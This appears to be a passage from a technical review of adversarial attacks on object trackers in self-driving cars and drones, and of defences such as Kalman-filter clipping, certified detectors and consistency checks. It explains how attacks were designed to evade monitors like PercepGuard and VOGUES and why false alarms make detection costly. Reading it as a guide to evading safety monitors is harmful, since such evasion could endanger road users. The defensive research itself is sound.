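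The result is an ellipsoid that contains the reachable errors, but only if all eigenvalues of $F$ are smaller than 1 in magnitude. In Murguia and Ruths' numerical example, the larger eigenvalue is about 0.63, so old errors fade quickly. They point out that an eigenvalue larger than 1 makes the reachable errors unbounded and that an eigenvalue of exactly 1 may do so, depending on how the states are linked. In a constant-velocity tracker, an eigenvalue of exactly 1 does make the errors unbounded.

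The ellipsoid is also probabilistic. It covers errors that build up from innovations below the threshold, and with a false alarm rate of 1%, each innovation stays below the threshold with 99% probability. If the frames are independent, the chance that 100 innovations in a row all stay below it is only 37%.

If the system monitors only the alarm rate, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1% by inserting arbitrarily large values in the few frames where an alarm would be normal. Murguia and Ruths suggest also monitoring the innovation's mean and variance. A tracker with a gate is less exposed to this attack because it discards such values, although each rejection widens the gate.

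A smaller gain also shrinks the ellipsoid. Murguia and Ruths reduced the main gain in their example from 1.16 to 0.13 while keeping a limit on the effect of ordinary noise. A gain of zero would remove the attacker's influence, but the filter would no longer use its sensor measurements.

Other work relaxes the assumption of Gaussian noise, which real detectors often violate. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calculates reachable errors without knowing the true noise distribution, but concludes that every design of its detector misses some subtle attacks.

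### An occasional trusted measurement

A system can bound the error by protecting only some of its measurements. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) studies an attacker who falsifies sensor messages on a vehicle's internal network. At certain times, the sensor adds a cryptographic code that the attacker can't forge. Jovanov and Pajic prove that, with suitable timing of these protected messages, either the estimation error stays bounded or the attack noticeably raises the alarm rate. This holds even if the attacker knows the timing and the model has eigenvalues of 1 or more.

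In three automotive case studies, protecting fewer than 10% of the messages was enough for acceptable control. But a bounded error can still be large. Suppose the example tracker gets one trusted detection per second, and the attacker places each of the other nine 1.5 m from the tracker's prediction, the first four to the left and the next five to the right. Ignoring noise, the track moves 3.9 m to the left, more than a lane width, and then returns far enough for the trusted detection to fall just inside the 99% gate.

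Camera attacks raise two further problems. A cryptographic code proves that the image came from the camera, but it can't reveal a patch on the car in front. An authenticated sensor message reports a known quantity, such as the vehicle's own speed, whereas a tracker has to decide which car a detection belongs to. If the attacker has already pulled the track away from the car, the tracker may treat the genuine detection as a new object.

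A second sensor that the attacker can't reach could provide the trusted measurement. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) also assumes that some sensors are secure, and its defence uses them to expose an attacker who knows the system and stays within the alarm's tolerance.

### The "certifiable security patch" for Kalman filters

Pan and colleagues developed their security patch, a change to the tracker's software, after attacking the tracker in Baidu Apollo. That tracker uses both camera and LiDAR detections to update the same track, so Apollo doesn't compare two independent tracks. LiDAR has more influence than the camera. In the version they examined, a track that matches a camera box but no LiDAR box still counts as unmatched.

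The attacker therefore needs to falsify only the LiDAR detections. Apollo's matching rule could accept a false box more than 6 m from the prediction if the box resembled the real one in every other way. In a simulator, Pan and colleagues shifted the box of a car driving beside the ego vehicle and then hid it. Apollo predicted that the car would cut in, so it braked hard. This demonstration used one simulated scene and no physical attack on a LiDAR, although the abstract presents it as proof that the tracker is unsafe even with sensor fusion.

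Pan and colleagues blame the Kalman filter for giving more weight to a detection when it lies further from the prediction. The formula in their appendix doesn't support this, because the gain does not depend on the innovation, which is the difference between the detection and the prediction. A detection twice as far away moves the estimate twice as far, but its weight is the same.

Their remedy still makes sense. It clips large innovations, as described earlier, but learns the limit from recent driving:

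1. The tracker stores the innovations of all tracks in a buffer, separately for each axis.
2. It removes extreme values, so that an attack can't easily raise the limit, and replaces old values as new ones arrive.
3. It fits a gamma distribution to the sizes of the remaining innovations and takes the 95th percentile as the limit $\delta_{\max}$.

**The theorem.** The attacker may shift the target's box by a distance $\lambda$ in a fraction $s$ of frames and hide it in a fraction $h$. For the ordinary filter, Pan and colleagues give the growth of the largest shift after $T$ frames as

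$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\Theta\!\left(e^{-\beta sT}\right)hT$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which the filter corrects errors and $\Theta$ stands for "up to a constant factor". With the patch, the formula is the same except that $\delta_{\max}$ replaces $\lambda$. They conclude that the patch reduces the growth by a factor of $\delta_{\max}/\lambda$ and that a suitable $\delta_{\max}$ keeps the error in the safe range.

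The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a growth rate with an unknown constant can't show that a shift stays below 0.895 m. The factor $hT$ also increases with time. The exponential factor implies that shifting the box in more frames weakens the attack, but the integral in the proof contains $1 - e^{-\beta sT}$, which increases with the number of shifted frames.

The reduction by $\delta_{\max}/\lambda$ is correct for a single shifted frame. In the example filter, one shift of 3 m followed by five hidden frames moves the track 3 m without clipping and only 0.25 m with a clipping limit of 0.25 m. But if the attacker keeps the false box 3.5 m to the side of the real car and the tracker keeps matching it, as Apollo's rule could allow, clipping only slows the track, which reaches the false box after 14 frames. The attack model permits this, so the promised reduction doesn't hold for every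 attack in the model.

According to another proposition, the patch almost never changes the track in normal driving. This conflicts with the 95th-percentile threshold, which by design clips roughly 5% of normal innovations on each axis.

Pan and colleagues tested four trackers on 21 drives from KITTI. They shifted the target's box once, by the largest distance at which the tracker would still match it, and then hid it for up to five frames.

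| Tracker | Largest shift, without and with the patch | Average shift, without and with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, LiDAR | 4.53 m, 0.30 m | 0.79 m, 0.05 m |
| AB3DMOT, an academic 3D tracker | 1.71 m, 0.58 m | 0.27 m, 0.09 m |
| Apollo, camera | 126 pixels, 91 pixels | 37 pixels, 27 pixels |
| Jia and colleagues' tracker, camera | 413 pixels, 196 pixels | 31 pixels, 26 pixels |

The error stayed below 0.895 m for both 3D trackers, so no attack on them succeeded by that standard. The improvement was much smaller for camera trackers, which the original hijacking attack targeted. The tests also used only the single-shift attack, against which clipping works best.

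In normal tracking, the patch lowered the accuracy scores of AB3DMOT and Jia and colleagues' tracker by at most about 0.02. The patch improved Apollo's security the most, but its effect on Apollo's normal accuracy is unknown because Pan and colleagues lacked some of the settings needed to measure it.

The choice of limit affects both safety and tracking accuracy. Setting it at the 99th percentile raised AB3DMOT's largest shift to 1.27 m, which is no longer safe, while setting it at the 90th reduced its tracking accuracy in normal driving from 0.854 to 0.554. At the 85th, the stricter limit unexpectedly raised Apollo's largest shift to 4.37 m, almost as much as without the patch. Pan and colleagues chose the 95th percentile because it worked best in these tests, so other roads or detectors may need a different value.

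In an unoptimised test version, the patch also made Apollo's LiDAR tracker 5 to 17 times slower, though the tracker still processed at least about 20 frames per second. Pan and colleagues did not test the patch in the complete Apollo system, and they acknowledge that an attacker who controls several objects' boxes might get around it.

### From certified boxes to certified tracks

A certified detector could provide the outside constraint that the Kalman filter lacks. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed median smoothing in *Detection as Regression*. The method works with any detector and needs no retraining. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the detector on each and takes the median of each box coordinate.

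A small change to the image can alter the median only slightly. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker's change has total size at most $\varepsilon$ (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), the new median must lie between the percentiles

$$\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$$

of the original noisy results, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\varepsilon = \sigma/2$, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

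This protects against faint changes across the image but not against a visible patch. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a 60×60 patch that changes every colour value by 0.5 has a total size of 52, about 400 times the change in the example with $\sigma = 0.25$.

Patch certificates use a more suitable model, in which the attacker can change every pixel in an area of limited size. Pan and colleagues cite DetectorGuard, a 2021 defence by Xiang and Mittal against patches that hide objects. But a guarantee that the detector won't miss a car would not stop hijacking, because the bounding box could still be in the wrong place.

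Suppose a detector could guarantee that each box lies within $r$ of the real car, and the tracker always matched the boxes correctly. False detections could then no longer keep moving away from the car along with the track. For the example filter and a car at constant velocity, adding up the largest possible effect of every past detection gives a maximum position error of $1.21r$, however long the tracking continues. With $r = 0.5$ m, the track would stay within about 0.6 m of the car.

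The guarantee is weakest at association. In the same example, the predicted position can be up to $1.42r$, or 0.71 m, from the car. A detection of the right car is then at most 1.21 m from that car's predicted position. The correct matches are guaranteed to have the smallest total distance only if the cars are more than twice that far apart, or 2.4 m. Cars in neighbouring lanes usually have that much space between them, but pedestrians walking together do not. An extra false box near the predicted position would also break the guarantee, and identity transfer can succeed even if every box is correct.

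The detector must also give its guarantee in nearly every frame. If each frame independently had a 90% chance of a guarantee, the chance that 20 consecutive frames all had one would be only 12%.

Recent work has not closed this gap. The review *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) lists certified defences as future work for object tracking. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tests three defences for end-to-end trackers, none of them certified. The attack lowered MOTR's combined score for detection and association from 58.6 to 45.9, and the best defence raised it only to 47.2. The defences worked better for MOTRv2, whose score fell from 60.0 to 39.3 and recovered to about 53. These results apply only to the tested attacks and do not bound the error under others.

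### Why conformal prediction is not a defence

Conformal prediction also offers guarantees for detectors and trackers, but they assume that no attacker has changed the data. The method measures a detector's errors on calibration examples. If 95% of the boxes lie within 0.4 m of the real object, it adds a margin of about 0.4 m to each new box, and about 95% of the enlarged boxes will contain the object.

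This requires the new data to follow the same distribution as the calibration data. *Collaborative Multi-Object Tracking with Conformal Uncertainty Propagation* (2023) states explicitly that all examples must be independent and identically distributed, and uses the resulting uncertainties in a Kalman filter to improve its predictions. A patch that shifts every box by 1.5 m violates this condition, and the 0.4 m margin would almost never reach the real car.

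*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) provides a guarantee for each class that accounts for the detector's classification mistakes. The guarantee covers the kind of mistakes found in the calibration data, but not labels chosen by an attacker. The paper leaves tracking to future work.

Li, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking*, extend the method to tracks. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the error rate is very likely to stay below a chosen limit. They construct a set of possible boxes for each object and a set of possible links between frames, and each set contains the correct answer with high probability. The second set is necessary because correct boxes can still be linked incorrectly between frames.

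Even without an attacker, a guarantee that holds for each frame becomes much weaker over a whole track. If each frame has a 5% chance of error and the errors can depend on each other in any way, the chance of at least one error in 20 frames can be as high as 100%. To guarantee all 20 frames with 95% probability, the method would need an error rate of 0.25% per frame, which requires wider margins.

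## What happens when the attacker knows about the checks?

An attacker who knows a fixed check can look for an attack that achieves its goal without triggering the alarm. A limit of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration, for instance, only slows the attacker, who needs 12 frames instead of nine to move a track across a lane. Two attacks from other research groups, one on a person-following drone and one on a car's LiDAR, passed PercepGuard almost undetected. Neither had to change an object's class, so neither did much that PercepGuard checks for.

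### A check as one more constraint

Let $\delta$ be a change to the scene, such as a printed pattern. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ L_{\text{goal}}(\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\delta)\le\tau,\quad \delta\in\mathcal{P}$$

where $L_{\text{goal}}$ is small when the attack works, $D$ is the defence's suspicion score, $\tau$ is its alarm threshold and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the changes the attacker can physically make. Without a defence, only the last condition applies. A defence stops the attack if no change in $\mathcal{P}$ both achieves the goal and keeps the score below the threshold. Its strength therefore depends on what the attacker wants and can alter, as well as on the check itself.

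*TrackShield* (2026) gives an example from attacks that aim to slow the tracker down. One defence caps the number of detections kept in each frame, but an earlier attack, SlowTrack, got around the cap by making tracks accumulate over many frames. If a tracker accepts 50 false detections per frame and keeps each resulting track for 30 frames, it could have to process 1,500 false tracks at once without exceeding a cap of 50 detections. TrackShield therefore limits the tracks, for example by restricting how many can start and deleting weakly matched ones.

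### What a fair test requires

A fair test assumes that the attacker knows the defence, including its networks and thresholds, because an attacker could buy the same vehicle or drone and reverse-engineer it. The test also needs a strong optimiser to search for attacks. A weak one may fail even when the defence can be beaten, which may be what happened with the genetic algorithm used against PhySense.

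An attack that evades the checks must still achieve its original goal. A patch that doesn't affect the track will pass any check, so a low alarm rate is meaningful only for attacks that work. The attack should also work in the physical world with the defence running, because a printed pattern loses detail and its appearance changes with the light.

The last requirement is a false positive rate measured on the same kind of data. If a defence flags half of all attacks and half of all normal cases, its alarms carry no information. A rate from another dataset can't replace this measurement, because cameras and behaviour differ between datasets.

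### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Many person-following drones estimate distance from the size of the tracker's box around the person. They fly forward when the box shrinks and back when it grows. In *FlyTrap*, the person being followed opens a patterned umbrella and points it at the drone. The tracker then outputs a small box inside the umbrella, and the drone flies closer as if the person had walked away.

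Size in the image is inversely proportional to distance. If the umbrella is $\lambda$ times as large as the person and the false box has $r$ times the umbrella's length in the image, the box regains its original size at

$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0$$

where $d_0$ is the starting distance. With $\lambda = 0.7$, $r = 0.25$ and a start at 12 m, the drone stops at 2.1 m. The paper elsewhere defines $r$ as a ratio of areas, which makes the effect weaker. A box with a quarter of the umbrella's area has half its length, so the drone would stop at 4.2 m.

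The researchers flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing the drones' software. In six flights, the umbrella drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 m to within 9 m, close enough for a net gun. A DJI Neo and a HoverAir normally follow at about 2 m, but the Neo came within 0.5 m in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. The researchers count these approaches as crashes. Only one of their umbrella patterns worked on these drones, and they had not designed it to evade any defence.

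For the tests against defences, the researchers used four trackers whose networks they knew. They sorted existing consistency defences into three groups and tested one from each:

| Group | What the defence examines | Examples | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box features | Shape, movement or distinctive points of the tracked box | PercepGuard, PhyScout | PercepGuard |
| Extra visual features | Evidence from other networks, such as body parts or texture | VOGUES, PhySense | VOGUES |
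| Ego vehicle state | Whether the vehicle or drone itself moves as expected | VisionGuard | VisionGuard |

The consistency-aware version of the attack must shrink the box and also pass the defence's checks. It has to keep the box shaped like a person to pass PercepGuard, and to pass VOGUES it also has to make the outputs of an object detector and a pose estimator match the tracker's output. The table gives the share of cases that raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers.

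| Defence | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Attack that ignores the defence | Consistency-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

**PercepGuard.** *FlyTrap* compares the 2.8% alarm rate under attack with the 5% false positive rate reported for PercepGuard on road video. The 0.7% false positive rate on the same drone videos is a better comparison, and it means the attack raises about four times as many alarms as normal tracking. But PercepGuard still misses 97% of attack cases, so it gives little protection.

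The result is less surprising because PercepGuard checks whether the box fits the object's class. The tracked object really is a person, and a smaller upright box still looks like one. PercepGuard was also built for road scenes, while the drone films someone from above in a field or car park. The test used only the boxes from the last ten frames, without the velocities that the extended version receives.

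Checking velocities might not have helped much. In one recorded flight, the DJI Mini 4 Pro flew forward at 5 m/s, and a person could plausibly run at that speed to keep ahead of it. The moment when the umbrella opens is more revealing, because if the box suddenly shrinks to a quarter of its height, a person 12 m away seems to jump to 48 m. None of the three defences explicitly limits this implied distance, though an attacker could respond to such a limit by making the box shrink less at first.

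The consistency-aware attack raised fewer alarms in VOGUES than an ordinary umbrella, which hides the body parts that VOGUES looks for. The researchers argue that the defence has to tolerate ordinary umbrellas, because the tracker can usually follow a person holding one. A setting that tolerates umbrellas would probably miss most of these attacks too. But if umbrellas are rare where the drone flies, an operator might accept the alarms they cause, and VOGUES would still flag about half of the attacked cases.

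The researchers also had to adapt VOGUES from tracking many objects to tracking one. They compared the track only with the detection that overlapped it most. This avoids false alarms but drops the original comparison of the number of boxes with the number of part sets. The original network for checking body movement was not public, so they trained their own. Their results apply to this adapted version, and the full VOGUES might do better or worse.

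The researchers tested VisionGuard on a simulated drone moving along a straight line. They trained it on one normal flight and tested it on another normal flight and one attacked flight, each lasting about 13 seconds. The attacked flight raised no alarm at any threshold they tried, even at settings where the normal one did. VisionGuard relies on attacks having erratic effects, but a single-object tracker follows the false box smoothly. This explanation is convincing, but the only evidence is one attacked flight.

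### Did the consistency-aware umbrella still work?

*FlyTrap* measures success on video as the share of frames in which the tracker's box is inside the umbrella, is small enough, and has high enough confidence. It averages this share over a range of size and confidence thresholds.

| Tracker | No defence considered | Designed to evade PercepGuard | Designed to evade VOGUES |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 78.7% | 76.8% | 69.4% |
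| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 35.6% | 51.1% | 41.4% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 50.8% | 53.5% | 40.6% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 49.1% | 47.6% | 40.5% |

Evading PercepGuard barely lowered the attacker's success rate, and in two cases the rate rose. An extra constraint can't raise the success rate if the optimiser always finds the best solution, so the original search must have missed better patterns, at least for AlexNet. These figures may therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

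Success rates and alarm rates appear in separate tables, so the share of attacks that succeeded without raising an alarm is unknown. If both rates count the same frames, that share is at least the success rate minus the alarm rate. This comes to at least 54% on average for PercepGuard and at least 37% for VOGUES with MixFormer. With the other three trackers, the alarm rate exceeds the success rate, so VOGUES could have flagged every successful frame.

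The test videos showed the same people and places as the videos used to design the patterns. When both the person and the place were new, the average success rate of the version that ignores defences fell from 53.6% to 34.0%. The paper gives no alarm rates for that case. The researchers also did not fly a drone with any of the three defences running, so the attack meets the requirement of physical success only without a defence.

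Bystanders might not recognize the attack either, even if the pattern on the umbrella is bold and obvious. In a survey of 200 people in the United States, 78.6% saw nothing abnormal in using an umbrella on a dry day, and only 5.9% found the attack pattern suspicious. This weakens the argument, made for both VOGUES and PhyScout, that attackers will avoid large visible changes because people would notice them.

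### A parked car that seems about to pull out

The drone attack was designed to evade PercepGuard, but *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* describes an attack that evaded it without being designed to. The attacker places a few ordinary objects, such as pieces of cardboard, around a parked car. These objects add points to the LiDAR scan, which shift and rotate the car's detected box. The victim's software then predicts that the parked car will drive into the victim's path.

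The attacker has to know the victim's detector, tracker and prediction network and control where the objects stand, but doesn't need live data from the victim. A brief error can be enough because prediction networks rely heavily on the latest position and heading. When the researchers changed only the latest of five input states, the average distance between the parked car's predicted path and the victim's planned path fell from 6.3 m to 2.7 m for one network and to 3.9 m for another.

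In tests of the attack on 100 nuScenes scenes, the parked car's predicted path crossed the victim's planned path in up to 63% of cases. This figure, which the paper calls a collision rate, measures predicted conflicts, not crashes.

In road tests at 5 and 10 km/h, the researchers recorded drives past a parked Tesla and ran the driving software on the recordings. The planned path changed by more than 1 m on average in 18 of 20 runs, compared with none of ten runs with randomly placed cardboard. In one scenario, moving each piece of cardboard by 10 cm reduced the successes to three out of five, and moving it by 30 cm reduced them to one.

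PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked cases (the 100 scenes, each at four speeds). This 1% rate is lower than every false positive rate that earlier tests found for PercepGuard in driving scenes, so all four alarms could be unrelated to the attack. The paper doesn't report how often PercepGuard flags the same scenes without the attack.

The attack usually moved the box by less than 1 m and left the correct label, "car", unchanged. The largest errors were in the heading, which sometimes reversed from one frame to the next. PercepGuard doesn't receive the heading, so it couldn't directly check these errors, which were the most suspicious part of the attack.

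The researchers tried a check on the heading instead. It applies the bicycle model's steering limit to the change in heading between two frames. If at least two changes exceed the limit, the check raises an alarm and replaces the suspicious states with ones the model predicts from earlier frames.

This check flagged 178 of the 400 cases (44.5%) and reduced the rate of predicted collisions from 40% to 25%. It assumed a very generous maximum steering angle of 1 radian, or 57°. With the 35° used in the earlier example, the permitted turn would be less than half as large, and the check might catch more attacks. The researchers didn't report how often even the generous limit flags normal scenes, which matters because a LiDAR detector can confuse the front and back of a parked car without any attack. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the check and keeps the heading steady.

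Two other defences changed the networks. Training the prediction network on attacked examples reduced the predicted collision rate from 40% to only 35%. Running the perception network five times, with random parts switched off each time, reduced it to 18% but required much more computation.

### Camouflage that changes with the viewing angle

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produce a smoother false movement by covering a car's body with a fixed pattern that affects a camera-based detector differently from different angles. As the victim drives past, the detected box moves a little further towards the victim's path in each of three frames, as if the car were starting to cut in. The attacker needs control of the car's painted surfaces and full knowledge of the detector, but no screen or projector.

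In the main tests, Ju and colleagues designed each pattern on some nuScenes scenes and tested it on others. The box moved an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 m in the three frames. The victim's software braked at 3 m/s² or harder in 55.3% of cases with one combination of tracking, prediction and planning software, and in 62.2% with another.

The abstract's figure of 87.5% comes from a group of only eight scenes, which were used both to design and to test the pattern. Some of the braking may also not result from the intended shift. When the part of the optimisation that pushes the box sideways was removed, the final shift was only 0.12 m, but the software still braked hard in 15.8% and 23.3% of cases.

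Ju and colleagues suggest sensor fusion, consistency checks and defences against patches, but they tested none of them. The shifts may be small enough to pass some of the earlier checks. If the three frames are annotated ones, which are half a second apart in nuScenes, the average false movement reaches about 0.46 m/s and never implies an acceleration above 0.5 m/s². Even the strictest sideways limit considered earlier, 1 m/s², would allow that.

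The shift may also be too small for position checks to detect. VOGUES would allow the track of a 1.8 m wide car to drift about 0.6 m, and the earlier comparison of camera and LiDAR tracks raised an alarm only above 1.07 m. The average final shift of 0.52 m is below both limits, although one of the paper's examples reached 1.16 m. PercepGuard would find no mismatch between class and motion, because the object would be classified as a car and move like one.

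Such a small shift can still cause hard braking because the prediction software extends it into the future. At 0.46 m/s, a car would move 2.8 m sideways in six seconds, which is most of a lane.

The attack exists only as patterns drawn onto recorded images, so nobody has shown that it works on a real car. It also depends heavily on the detector. When Ju and colleagues tried a pattern on a detector it wasn't designed for, the final shift was at most 0.13 m.

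### Why the defences did better in their own authors' tests

In the tests reported in its original paper, PercepGuard detected at least 85% of adaptive attacks that used small patches. VOGUES detected every adaptive projector attack that fooled the detector or tracker. The table shows how well the later tests meet the requirements for a fair comparison.

| Test | Designed to evade the defence | Attack's success on the same data | Physical test with the defence | Alarm rate without an attack |
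|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, PercepGuard | Yes | Yes, but reported separately | No | 0.7% |
| Umbrella, VOGUES | Yes | Yes, but reported separately | No | 3.7%, or 66.3% with an ordinary umbrella |
| Umbrella, VisionGuard | Unclear | Simulated approach | No | Varies with the threshold |
| LiDAR attack, PercepGuard | No | 40% predicted collisions | No | Not reported |
| Camouflage | No defence tested | Not applicable | No | Not applicable |

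Much of the difference comes from the attacker's goal. PercepGuard was tested against attacks that made a car register as a "person", so the attacker had to make the car's track look like a pedestrian's. The later attacks leave the class correct, which avoids this conflict between class and motion. AdvTraj, the identity-transfer attack, doesn't need a false detection.

An attack on trajectory prediction also needs a smaller shift than a hijacking attack. Hijacking has to separate the track from its object, which creates a large mismatch that VOGUES can detect. An attack on trajectory prediction only has to make the object appear to start a dangerous movement. If the checks were tight enough to catch a half-metre shift, their thresholds would be close to the detector's normal errors.

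The attacks also differed in how much of the scene the attacker could alter. The projectors used against VOGUES left parts of the real person visible. An umbrella can hide the upper body completely, so the attacker can show the pose estimator a false person instead of having to suppress those parts. PercepGuard's own digital tests had already suggested that this freedom helps the attacker, with a detection rate of only 42% when the attacker could change most of the scene.

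## What do false alarms cost?

Attacks are common in tests but rare on the road, so even an accurate check will raise mostly false alarms there. If attackers target one track in 10,000, a check with a 99% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate will raise about 500 false alarms for every attack it detects. Braking hard after each alarm would probably cause more harm than the attacks.

### Why the published rates can't be ranked

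The next table lists the main false positive rates and the unit used to calculate each one. The last column assumes 200 tracks an hour, ten LiDAR scans a second and 30 camera frames a second.

| Defence | False positive rate | Unit counted | Data | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 5% | Track | BDD100K | 10 |
| PercepGuard with velocities | 8% | Track | Carla | 16 |
| TAME | 4.1% | Object | nuScenes | 8 |
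| PhySense | 0% to about 5% | Sequence with one object of interest | KITTI, nuScenes, Carla | 0–10 |
| VOGUES | 3.29% | Image or video | Driving and surveillance | Unknown |
| ADoPT | 4.5–9.3% | LiDAR scan | nuScenes | 1,600–3,300 |
| ADAV | About 19% | Camera frame | Dashcam videos | 20,500 |

PercepGuard's 5% false alarm rate corresponds to ten false alarms an hour, while ADoPT's similar rate of 4.5% corresponds to about 1,600. The practical difference is probably smaller, because alarms in neighbouring scans often have the same cause and a driver would experience them as one. The VOGUES rate has no hourly equivalent because it is a proportion of whole images and videos.

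Results also depend on the choice of data. PercepGuard's false positive rate was 0.7% on the drone videos in *FlyTrap* and over 23% in two comparisons by other researchers. Detection rates vary too. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* reports that the LiDAR defence CARLO detects 94.5% of attacks, but Cho and colleagues measured about 48%.

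*TrackShield* can make tracking less accurate without raising an alarm. With its default settings, it lowers the tracking accuracy score on unattacked video from 57.57 to 56.51. This drop measures the average loss of accuracy, but not how often the defence removes a genuine track.

### One correct alarm in 500

Let $\pi$ be the share of tracks under attack, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

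$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f} = \frac{0.0001\times 0.99}{0.0001\times 0.99 + 0.9999\times 0.05} \approx 0.2\%$$

At 200 tracks an hour, the vehicle meets one attack every 50 hours. In that time, the check raises about 500 false alarms, or ten an hour. Even if the check detected every attack, nearly all alarms would still be false. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

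An assumed rate of one attack in 10,000 tracks is probably also far too high. If attackers target one track in a million, only about one alarm in 50,000 is correct.

Showing that a false positive rate is at most 0.01% would require a much larger test than those published so far. By a standard statistical rule, 95% confidence requires about 30,000 genuine tracks with no false alarms. Man and colleagues used about 5,000 objects from BDD100K, and Muller and colleagues used 3,042 unattacked samples.

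The 5% false positive rate is common partly by convention. According to Ferreira and colleagues, one of the usual measures for safety monitors is the detection rate at the threshold where the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs. This makes it possible to compare monitors on the same data, but it doesn't mean that a vehicle could operate with that false positive rate.

### Waiting for a second or third alarm

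A simple way to reduce false alarms is to respond only after several consecutive alarms. If errors are independent, requiring three in a row lowers the false positive rate from 5% to $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%. The detection rate falls only to 97%.

But errors often persist. Suppose 1% of genuine tracks trigger the check every time and the rest trigger it at random, with the overall average still 5%. The table compares the two cases for one attack in 10,000 tracks.

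| Rule for responding | False positive rate, independent errors | Correct alarms | False positive rate, some persistent errors | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 5% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Two in a row | 0.25% | 3.8% | 1.16% | 0.8% |
| Three in a row | 0.0125% | 44% | 1.01% | 1.0% |
| Three out of five | 0.12% | 7.9% | 1.06% | 0.9% |

When errors persist across frames, waiting for a third alarm instead of acting on the second gains almost nothing, and the false positive rate can't fall below 1% however many alarms the rule requires. Such errors are likely in practice because their causes, such as a person riding a scooter, low sun or an odd manoeuvre, last for many frames.

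A long waiting period can also cause the defense to miss attacks. Li and Velipasalar require a suspicious result in every frame for as long as the tracker's reserved age. If that is 60 frames and each frame has an independent 99% chance of detection, only 55% of attacks would trigger an alarm. Their formula also needs a correction because it multiplies a plus or minus sign for each frame, so two normal frames cancel out and the result still indicates an attack. They presumably meant a normal frame to count as zero.

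Checking several groups of frames also takes time. PercepGuard needs about five frames, which took a second in its tests. Three separate groups would take three seconds, during which a vehicle at 40 mph travels 54 m. The same vehicle could stop in 20 m by braking at 8 m/s². Three overlapping groups would need only seven frames, or 1.4 seconds, but neighbouring groups would share four of their five frames and therefore most of their errors.

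### Which harmless events raise alarms?

An aborted lane change can look like a falsified track. If a driver moving left at 2 m/s notices another car and is moving right at 1 m/s one second later, the average sideways acceleration is 3 m/s². That reaches the acceleration limit considered earlier, even without noise in the estimate.

Occlusion can set off VOGUES and rules against sudden appearances, missing frames can mislead PercepGuard, and motion blur can confuse VOGUES.

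Unusual vehicles raise alarms because they don't fit the training examples. A car pulling a long trailer may have the dimensions of a truck. Ferreira and colleagues mention an overturned truck, which is still a truck but looks unfamiliar. They also mention a pedestrian detector trained on summer images and then applied to people in winter clothes.

The same problem affects people who are rare in the training data. Someone on an electric scooter stands like a pedestrian but may travel at 20 km/h, like a cyclist. A wheelchair user has a lower and wider bounding box than someone walking. PercepGuard's five classes on BDD100K include neither group, so their movement may contradict whichever label the detector chooses.

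An average false positive rate can hide this. Suppose one track in 100 belongs to a wheelchair or scooter user, and the check persistently flags half of these tracks but only 4.5% of the others. The overall false positive rate is still about 5%. Making the vehicle wait for three alarms lowers that rate, but it doesn't help the users who are persistently flagged. If the other errors are independent, wheelchair and scooter users then account for about 98% of the remaining false alarms.

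How a false alarm affects a wheelchair user depends on how the vehicle responds. If the vehicle treats the suspicious track as less reliable, it may leave the person too little room. If it brakes hard, wheelchair users will experience more sudden stops near them. Testers could reveal the problem by reporting separate false alarm rates for different road users. These rates can differ greatly between groups. Reifschneider's boat check, for example, raised false alarms about 2.5 times as often for recreational boats as for harmless vessels overall.

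### What should the vehicle do after an alarm?

With 505 false alarms for every correct one, a response is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 505 times as much harm during an attack as it causes during a false alarm. Saving a few seconds of data easily meets this condition, but emergency braking probably doesn't.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Effect during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Log the data | Storage and later review | No immediate protection |
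| Lower the track's confidence | The vehicle may pay too little attention to a real person | The false track has less influence |
| Keep both possible positions | Larger gaps and some needless slowing | The vehicle still avoids the real object |
| Slow down gently | Lost time | More time to collect evidence |
| Hand over to the driver | Distraction and eventually distrust | Helps only if the driver reacts in time |
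| Brake hard | Risk of a rear-end collision | Avoids a real obstacle but also stops for a false one |

Most research on safety monitors does not address what should happen after an alarm, according to Ferreira and colleagues. Man and colleagues, for instance, leave the planning software outside the scope of PercepGuard. Where a response is specified, it is often a handover or emergency braking. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can be hazardous when someone has to react quickly, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

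They also describe milder options, such as consulting a backup sensor or replacing an uncertain choice between "car" and "truck" with the broader class "vehicle". A similar fallback to "vulnerable road user" would suit someone on a scooter, because the vehicle would keep its distance without determining the exact class.

Keeping both positions works best when an attack moves a car's track out of the lane, because the planning software still accounts for the real car. It works less well when an attack moves a parked car's track into the road, because the vehicle also slows for the false position and the attack partly succeeds.

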